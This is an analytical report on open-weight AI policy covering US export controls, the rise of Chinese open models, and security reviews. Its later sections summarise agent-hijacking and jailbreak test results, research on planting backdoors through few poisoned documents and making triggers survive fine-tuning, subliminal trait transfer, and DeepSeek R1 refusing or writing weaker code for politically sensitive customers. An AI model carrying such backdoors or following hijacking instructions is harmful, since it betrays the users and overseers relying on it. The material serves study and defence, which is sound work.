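The most common objection to controlling open weights is that nobody can recall published information. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for restricting open models that fail a safety assessment, but it also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Peng's point is convincing for weights that are already published, but it does not settle whether a developer should need permission before publishing weights for the first time. Such a requirement would raise the question in Bernstein's case again, and no court had decided whether weights count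 as speech.

The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind these controls, requires officials to consider three things before they control an emerging technology: how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, but wants regulators to keep reviewing the question as AI changes. R1 strengthened this conclusion, because a Chinese company published a model close to o1 less than two months after OpenAI released the full version. The case for control is stronger when American laboratories have a real lead and no downloadable foreign model could replace the one a licence would restrict.

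### What the Entity List does

Commerce put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in the same week as the weights rule. Commerce alleged that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

Anyone sending Zhipu an item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence, even if the item isn't on the control list, and Commerce refuses applications by default. Unlike a Treasury sanction, the listing doesn't freeze Zhipu's assets, and it doesn't by itself forbid Americans to buy from the company.

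People can still download Zhipu's open-weight GLM models, because the export regulations do not cover published weights and the downloader sends Zhipu nothing that needs a licence. A user who does send something to Zhipu may need a licence because of the listing.

| What happens | Licence needed because of the listing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US firm downloads published GLM weights | No | The weights are published and come from Zhipu |
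| The firm fine-tunes them and sells the product to American customers | No | Zhipu takes no part in the sale |
| Zhipu downloads Llama | No | Meta has published the weights |
| The US firm sends Zhipu its private fine-tuned weights | Yes | Unpublished weights leave the United States for a listed company |
| An engineer pastes unpublished technical data into Zhipu's hosted chatbot | Probably | The data may count as technology exported to Zhipu |
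| A distributor sells Zhipu advanced Nvidia chips | Yes | Export regulations cover the chips |

The listing can therefore slow Zhipu's work on new models by making chips harder to get, but it leaves Americans free to build on the finished ones. Preventing that would require another kind of rule, such as a ban on federal purchases.

### The House report and the end of the rule

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended such a purchasing ban in an April 2025 report on DeepSeek. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models through distillation and relying on restricted chips.

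The evidence for these charges was uneven. The accusation about data concerned DeepSeek's app and website, not copies of R1 that people run themselves. Security researchers had found code on the login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, but the committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data was passing through. The committee cited a finding that the chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on 85% of politically sensitive topics. Some of this censorship came from filters on the hosted service and some from the model itself, which government tests later examined. The distillation charge rested largely on what American companies, including OpenAI, had told the committee.

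The committee used an outside estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. Washington had restricted all four types by April 2025, but at different times. DeepSeek or its sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, could have bought all except the H100s legally before the restrictions.

The committee also described DeepSeek's ties to the state. It said that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled the company and that DeepSeek operated in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou. That suggests state support but isn't evidence of state ownership.

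The proposed purchasing ban covered models of Chinese origin, but the committee did not explain how to classify models of mixed origin, such as R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The committee also wanted BIS to define dangerous models by what they can do, such as help someone make weapons, as well as by the number of operations used to train them. That would have addressed the weakness R1 had exposed in compute thresholds, but it would have required tests that everyone accepted.

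On 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the whole January rule, which it called ill-conceived and counterproductive, and told its staff not to enforce it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule. It also describes new Commerce guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would break US export controls. Commerce promised a replacement rule but gave no date.

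Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the rescission to Congress. GAO answered in the legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued in May. Commerce maintained that it had only begun to rescind the rule, and a year after the announcement it had taken none of the formal steps to finish. GAO therefore treated the rescission as incomplete, but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit that decision to Congress before it could take effect. ECCN 4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a company that sent a large closed model's weights abroad could still legally need a licence, even though Commerce had told its officials to ignore the rule.

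## 2025: Chinese models become the most common starting point

While the US government was dropping its control on closed weights, developers were moving from American open models to Chinese ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and grouped them by where each model's developer is headquartered. Europe led at first because of the French company Mistral, and Llama 3 put the United States ahead in 2024. In late July 2025, Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads counted from November 2023. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

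Alibaba was responsible for most of this. Its Qwen models had 942 million of those downloads, and their share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese models together had 70%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

The lead has since grown. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT. At the end of November, Chinese models held most of the top places in Hugging Face's popularity rankings.

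### What a download, a derivative and a token measure

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download. A firm that copies a model once and runs it for a million customers therefore adds one download, while a testing program that fetches a small model 500 times a day adds 15,000 a month. Such programs are common. For example, vLLM, software many companies use to run language models, automatically fetches an old Meta model whenever its developers test a change, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

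Longpre and colleagues tried to remove this noise. They counted at most one download per user per day, which would cut the testing program's downloads to 30 a month, and for their main comparisons they excluded models more than a year old. They also included image, speech and other models. On this count China was ahead by little more than a percentage point in the year to August 2025. But over half of the downloads were of models uploaded by individuals or international online groups, which the researchers did not assign to either country. One such group, LM Studio Community, converts other people's models to run on personal computers and accounted for 16.4% of all downloads.

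Chinese models lead in every count cited here, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the same project's public dashboard, which relies on raw download counts, and found that Chinese models had over 45% of 2025 downloads of recent models. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%.

Declared derivatives are closer to what this report is about, since someone has changed the model and uploaded the result. But a derivative nobody uses counts as much as one with a million users, and at least half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. The count also omits private derivatives and public ones whose uploaders leave the optional label blank. Lambert and Brand excluded format conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer, but a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 still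 turned out to be mostly spam.

Token counts are closer to a measure of actual use, because they show how much text a model reads and writes. The largest public source is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of 100 trillion tokens. The records show the model and the length of each request but not its text. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Using data from the same service, Lambert and Brand reported a Chinese share of 72.7% for January 2026. The two results are compatible because the second covers only the ten most used open models and excludes closed ones.

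Token counts favour long jobs. A coding agent that rereads a large program all day can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions. OpenRouter's data also excludes everyone who runs their own copy of a model or buys directly from a company such as OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use it because its customers and selection of models are limited, and because it overstates the use of models that have no other API. Its rankings can also change very quickly. A model that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January. By mid-2026 the six most popular models on the service were all Chinese, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

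Scientific papers also provide evidence, because researchers usually name the models they used. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research. Software separated use from passing mentions with about 89% accuracy. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, since authors who compare many models will include the popular ones anyway. OpenAI's closed GPT models fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen reached 22%, and Llama fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6%.

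After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The latter figure was 0.3% in 2023. This comparison is uncertain because Dunivin could establish an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share | American share |
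|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Every download of about 1,500 open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | New declared derivatives of those models | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Longpre and colleagues | One download per user per day, open models of all types under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter, open and closed models | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% (open models only) | Not separated |
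| Dunivin | Papers that used one family, open or closed | January to June 2026 | About 27% (open models only) | At least 65% |

China leads in the first three rows, which compare only open models, but its share was still a minority in the last two, which include closed models. A developer who wants weights to build on will probably start from Qwen, but that doesn't mean most AI use has moved to Chinese models.

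### How many models descend from Qwen?

Counts published in 2026 run from over 100,000 to over 300,000. Most of the spread comes from different dates and definitions.

Hugging Face's spring report, of 17 March, counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family. Luong's figure six days later, "over 100,000", is consistent with that. In August Hugging Face counted 151,448, and Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 new ones had appeared each day that year. At that rate, the 150 days between the two reports would have added 27,000 to 31,500, for a total of roughly 140,000 to 145,000, so ordinary growth explains most of the difference. Growth at the same rate from the August count would have brought the total to about 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November. Hugging Face's actual figure was over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告*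 (2026), a Chinese news report.

The spring report also gives a figure of "over 200,000", which counts every model with a Qwen tag. A model can carry the tag just because it uses Qwen's file layout, so the tag doesn't prove that the model's weights came from Qwen. The highest count comes from Alibaba, which claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune (2026) reported in August. That was twice what Hugging Face found that month. Alibaba may be including other sites, such as its own ModelScope, as it does when it claims 3 billion downloads.

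Even the narrower figure includes many models that took little work to make. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), an automated news summary, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. That is equal to 19% of the August total, and Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54 of them. The conversions show that people want to run Qwen, but they gave the models no new abilities.

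### Why developers chose Chinese models

Chinese open models probably led in quality before they led in use. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in quality can produce a big lead in use, because developers tend to pick the best model available when they start a project.

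Many people credit permissive licences for the popularity of Chinese models, though licences may matter to a company's lawyers without deciding what most people download. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters allow adaptation and commercial use fairly freely, as 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports from Hugging Face's data, while Meta's licence is stricter. But developers moved on from Mistral's first model despite its fully permissive licence, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 89.4 million downloads by May 2026 even though it came with a licence that ruled out commercial use.

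There is better evidence for the range of sizes. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Alibaba releases many of them. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. DeepSeek, which concentrates on very large models, has far fewer downloads than Qwen overall, although it leads among models above 250 billion parameters and served 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with Qwen's 5.6 trillion.

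Frequent releases help because interest in a model fades quickly, after about six weeks on average according to Hugging Face. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception and then published little. By August its models had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten open models. People who build derivatives moved away from Llama more slowly, and about a tenth of new derivatives were still based on it into 2026.

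Price is a reason to choose a Chinese open model over an American closed one. In January 2026, hosted access to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on a general index of ability. But price can't explain why someone downloading weights would pick Qwen over Llama, since both are free.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

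Baidu, the Chinese search company, published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 looks like a more immediate cause of this growth than state support, since China's five-year plan had promoted open-source communities since 2021. Official approval may still have made it easier for companies to follow DeepSeek. A State Council document of August 2025 called for a "thriving open-source ecosystem", and Luong says Beijing subsidises the use of existing models as well as the data centres.

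Another explanation is the shortage of chips. A company that can't get enough chips to serve customers around the world can publish its weights and let customers supply the hardware. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers (another estimate for China is $98 billion).

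Alibaba also has a commercial motive for releasing model weights. It sells cloud computing, and developers who already use Qwen may rent machines from Alibaba to run it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes openness at Alibaba as an "ecosystem and infrastructure strategy". Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, which fits a business calculation better than openness for its own sake.

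### Did American export controls feed Chinese openness?

If chip shortages encouraged openness, American controls may have strengthened the ecosystem they were meant to hold back. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of this on GitHub, the main website for sharing software code. It counts "forks", copies that developers make of other people's projects, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States, and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

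They compared each week with the one just before the event, first for projects related to language models and then for other projects:

*effect = (change in China − change in US, language-model projects) − (change in China − change in US, other projects)*

The second bracket should remove the effect of anything that affected all Chinese activity on GitHub. For the language-model projects alone, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. This difference was largest around the export controls, as one would expect if chips were the reason.

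The design has serious problems, starting with how it identifies Chinese users. The researchers had no locations for most users, so they assigned every fork made up to and including hour 17 of the day to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so if the researchers did not convert them, "China" includes the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A rise in forks from Berlin or Bangalore would then look like a Chinese response.

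Some of the policy dates also fall close to other events that could affect the results. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 13 days after the CHIPS Act became law, and DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls. Either release could have set off a burst of copying that had nothing to do with policy, and comparing with unrelated software would not correct for that. The baseline week for October 2022 fell during China's National Day holiday, so some of the rise may come from people going back to work.

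Fork counts also don't show why Alibaba or DeepSeek decided to publish weights. They measure how often developers copy code, and they include Chinese developers who copy Meta's code.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on efficiency, in areas such as compression and efficient fine-tuning, grew relative to American research after 2022. One would expect this from researchers short of chips, but Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers, so overall growth in Chinese AI research could produce the same pattern.

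They claim only that the controls are associated with the growth of open AI, and the study's design can't establish more. A better test would compare Chinese companies that had stockpiled chips before October 2022 with those that had not, and see which published more model weights afterwards. For now it is plausible that the controls contributed. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls, and it worked hard to use them efficiently. A shortage of chips better explains why DeepSeek worked on efficiency than why it gave the results away.

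### The two loops

In the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong argues that open models give China self-reinforcing advantages. In the "digital loop", cheap open models attract developers, whose work leads to better models, which attract more developers. In the "physical loop", the same models let factories, warehouses and robot makers use AI cheaply. Their machines produce data that isn't on the internet, which companies use to train better industrial AI. Chip controls mostly affect the first loop, because running a modest model in a factory takes far fewer advanced chips than training a new one. If Luong is right, controls could achieve their goals and still leave China with an important lead.

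The digital loop starts well. The download figures support the link from open release to wide use, and there is some evidence that users then improve the models. Jin and colleagues looked at 1,792 derivatives on a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that the best ones repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. (Some of that is luck, since the best of hundreds of attempts will usually look good.)

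It is less clear how those improvements get back to Alibaba. The company can study published derivatives and read bug reports, but it learns nothing from a firm that runs Qwen privately. OpenAI receives every request its customers make, so it may well learn more from each user. Chinese laboratories learn from each other, as when DeepSeek built on Qwen, but American laboratories can read the same papers and download the same weights.

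Llama's history casts doubt on the last link, that better models lead to lasting adoption. In late 2024 Llama had the most derivatives and the largest community, but Meta lost that lead within about a year, which suggests that popularity does not reliably sustain itself. Qwen's lead could be just as fragile if Alibaba releases a weak model or stops publishing its models.

The physical loop is harder to test. China has an enormous manufacturing base, and its "AI+" policy of August 2025 sets goals for using AI across industry. We can't tell from those goals how many factories run open models, or whether they would otherwise have used closed ones. Factories that adopt AI will produce data, but the data has to reach someone who trains models. Beijing has let companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it and perhaps to withhold it. Some physical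 data is already public, and Americans can use it too. Hugging Face had 26,991 robotics datasets in 2025, up from 1,145 a year earlier.

Data from a welding line will probably improve welding robots more than it improves general-purpose models. Better robots could still be worth a lot to China, and this is the strongest part of Luong's case. But the benefit depends more on having the factories than on who made the model, since a Chinese factory could have fine-tuned Llama for the same job.

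### The American response in July and August 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, about a week before Chinese models took the lead in total downloads. The plan argued that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", and that the United States needed leading open models of its own. NTIA had made a similar case a year earlier, when American open models were still ahead.

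The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. To encourage publication, it proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to buy, expanding researchers' access to computing and models, and having NTIA help small businesses adopt open models. It did not set aside money to train an open model. The plan also called for tighter enforcement of chip controls, so the government would promote American open models while still trying to slow the Chinese companies that competed with them.

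On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They came in two sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion for each token and fits on a single high-end chip. The smaller can run on a good laptop. OpenAI reported that the larger nearly matched o4-mini, one of its hosted reasoning models, on standard tests.

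Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version stayed below the level it classified as high risk. The test partly addressed Withers's concern about fine-tuning, but not his concern about techniques invented later.

The two gpt-oss models were very popular for their size. Lambert and Brand found that 180 days after release, the larger one had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model in its size class had at the same age. By late May 2026 the two models had 106 million downloads between them, fewer than the 153.6 million Qwen received in February alone.

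The gpt-oss models did less well as a starting point for other models. OpenAI released only the finished versions, with most of the weights already rounded to about 4 bits, and did not release the base models that many fine-tuners prefer. Lambert and Brand name Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, but not OpenAI, as the main alternatives to Qwen among new derivatives. In the first half of 2026, gpt-oss accounted for 0.7% of Dunivin's single-family papers, although that share may rise because papers appear months after the research.

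## Late 2025: what security reviews found and what derivatives inherit

As developers moved to Chinese models, American reviewers began testing the weights. People who call these models a security risk may mean any of three things. A user's prompts and files may go to the servers of the company that made the model, where the company or its government can read them. The weights may contain a flaw or a bias, such as a tendency to follow instructions the model should ignore. Or other people may use the model to do harm, for example by writing malware.

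A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines removes only the data risk. The table also covers a case that Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, treats separately, in which a third company hosts the model. (Hartford makes fine-tuned models that refuse fewer requests.)

| Risk | Developer hosts the model | A third company hosts it | The user runs a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
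| Data reaches the developer | Yes | Only if the host passes it on | No |
| Flaws or bias in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse by other people | The developer can cut them off | The host can cut them off | Nobody can cut off people with their own copies |

Running a model on a different host does not change its weights. DeepSeek's V3 still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre when researchers tested it on Microsoft's Azure service, according to *Red Lines*, an assessment for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (Remler, 2026).

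### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department as part of its standards agency, NIST. The AI Action Plan required it to evaluate leading Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

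Some of the largest gaps were in resistance to "agent hijacking". An AI agent reads emails, websites and code on its user's behalf, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

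CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more to a company that puts the model behind a public chatbot than to criminals who download it, since they can train its safeguards away.

CAISI measured censorship by asking 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points appeared in the answers.

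| Model | Release (2025) | Score in English | Score in Chinese | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January | 0.9% | 9.3% | Remler |
| R1-0528 | May | 15.9% | 25.7% | Remler |
| V3.1 | August | 5% | 12% | Ticong |
| American models | Various | 2–3% | 2–3% | Ticong |

Remler concludes that Chinese models follow the party more closely with each new release. R1-0528's higher score than R1's supports this, but the later V3.1 scored lower. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model scored about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English. It warns against comparing these scores directly with September's, because CAISI had added questions. A firm that tests a derivative only in English could miss most of the censorship its Chinese-speaking customers would encounter.

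CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. That result was out of date by May 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and NIST reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Hartford called the September evaluation a political hit piece. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited such criticism by announcing it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford's main objection is that CAISI did not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's app and running its weights. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, which cited rising downloads alongside warnings about national security, but it doesn't affect the hijacking and censorship results, which came from tests of the weights.

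He also complains that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun, and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. CAISI did test gpt-oss, but one open American model is too few to show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses come from its country of origin or from spending little on safety. A later result suggests that spending is the more likely cause. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and NIST (2026) described it as potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

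### Worse code for politically sensitive customers

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the security of R1's code varied with the customer it was written for. CrowdStrike had asked R1 to write software and changed only the description of the customer, for example to "a financial institution based in Tibet". The description had no bearing on the task, so the code should have been equally secure each time.

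CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions and sent each combination to the model five times, for 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code. A human analyst checked 85 of the grades and found that the grader had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran the model's raw weights and sent the same requests to other models, including two Western open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

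When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, 19% of R1's code had vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for one of the Western models. When the prompt said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the code in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. No outside filter was running, so the refusals came from the model's weights.

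Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking result, since it gave no comparable figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. Some arithmetic helps here. Each description produced 250 answers. If the descriptions had no effect and the answers were independent, the share with vulnerabilities would still vary between descriptions, with a standard deviation of:

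*√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points*

The highest of 121 such results would typically be about 25%, and the Tibet figure is only slightly above that. Better evidence is that several descriptions gave statistically significant results, and that the three that CrowdStrike names (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet) are all sensitive in China. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern. The grader could have produced it if it marked code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet, and 85 human checks are too few to rule that out.

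CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests, but did not test, that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations affected the code it wrote. Researchers call such side effects "emergent misalignment", after experiments in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

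### Does a local copy contain the risk?

Remler's *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, makes the fullest case that it does not. The assessment covers seven leading Chinese developers. It separates how the Chinese state uses their models from what the state gains when the models spread abroad, and considers the military, political and economic effects of each.

Remler accepts that a local copy sends no data to China. But the copy is still politically slanted and easy to hijack, and code it writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. Remler also expects wide use to give Chinese developers leverage, for instance over chip makers who want their hardware to run Qwen well.

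CAISI's tests support the points about slant and hijacking. The point about leverage is a forecast, but developers left Llama quickly, which suggests that users can switch when they want to. Remler's legal argument seems stronger than either. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require them to report security vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. Chinese intelligence services could therefore learn about a weakness in a popular model before its foreign users do, without having planted it. Running the model locally wouldn't protect those users.

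The same is true of any developer that tells its government about a flaw first, but Chinese law requires developers to do so. Remler notes that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider to say it had rigorously tested a Chinese model before offering it to customers.

### Hidden triggers and further training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model correctly names the capital of Peru even if the user suggests Quito, but when a certain short phrase comes first, it agrees that the answer is Quito. Someone who didn't know the phrase would see only the correct behavior.

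Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding a few hundred documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Since much of that text comes from the public web, an outsider could try this against an American developer as easily as a Chinese one. Gibberish is easy to teach, though, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents.

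A derivative inherits a trigger planted in its base model only if the trigger survives later training by people who don't know about it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that had Qwen3's design but not Alibaba's weights. They planted a trigger during pretraining, then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a trigger made of ordinary text still worked on 92.7% of test prompts, while one made of rare characters worked on only 10.5%. A prompt counted if the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts, so both figures favor the attacker. In the smallest model, the ordinary-text trigger worked on only 13.1% of prompts, so larger models seem to retain more of its effect.

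In other experiments, backdoors faded. Souly and colleagues saw one weaken slowly as they continued training on clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard backdoors in Qwen and Llama models lost 50% to 70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning, but that backdoors designed to last kept over 99%. Later training can even strengthen a backdoor, as a clean round of reinforcement learning did in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026).

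Fine-tuning may therefore remove accidental contamination or a clumsy attack. It is poor protection against a developer who wants a backdoor to last, because that developer controls all of the base model's training and can test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up another model's traits from data that has no visible connection to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning". They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on those numbers alone. The student then began to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but mostly disappeared otherwise.

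A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the base, and its weights differ from the base's by Δ. Its output on some prompt then differs from the base's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table showing how strongly each weight affects each output. The student starts as a plain copy of the base. A small step of training to match the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is:

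*Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²*

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. It will usually move closer, even if the prompt is about numbers and the teacher's change was about cats. The argument does not hold for a student with a different base, because its *J* is different.

The effect is less robust than this suggests. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After they trained an adapter on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to 50.4%. It rose this much only when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, Qwen's default one. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama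 3.1.

The finding is only partly reassuring, because many people who build on Qwen use adapters and some leave the default instruction in place. A firm that uses one Qwen derivative to write training data for another could pass on a bias that nobody would spot by reading the data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the model trained on such data may also acquire related traits. Nobody has shown that political censorship spreads this way.

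### Does censorship survive fine-tuning?

The most direct evidence comes from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. CrowdStrike tested it alongside R1 and found the same bias against politically sensitive customers, often stronger. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two models were built on different base models. R1's outputs probably contained the bias, and Llama learned it as it would anything else in its training data.

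Developers can also remove censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Can Rager and colleagues later tested a 70-billion-parameter version and found it largely free of censorship at full precision. Some refusals returned when they tested a copy with weights rounded to fewer digits, as many users run. The further training had apparently suppressed part of the old behaviour without erasing it.

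Neither example shows what happens to Qwen's censorship when a firm fine-tunes the model on unrelated data, such as insurance claims. The backdoor experiments suggest that this training would weaken the censorship but leave some of it, though a broad political slant may behave differently from a single trigger. A firm could check by asking the model questions like CAISI's before and after fine-tuning, in both Chinese and English.

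### What a clean test is worth

Suppose one prompt in a million sets off some harmful behaviour, and a reviewer tries 100,000 prompts chosen at random from normal use. The chance of missing it every time is:

*(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90*

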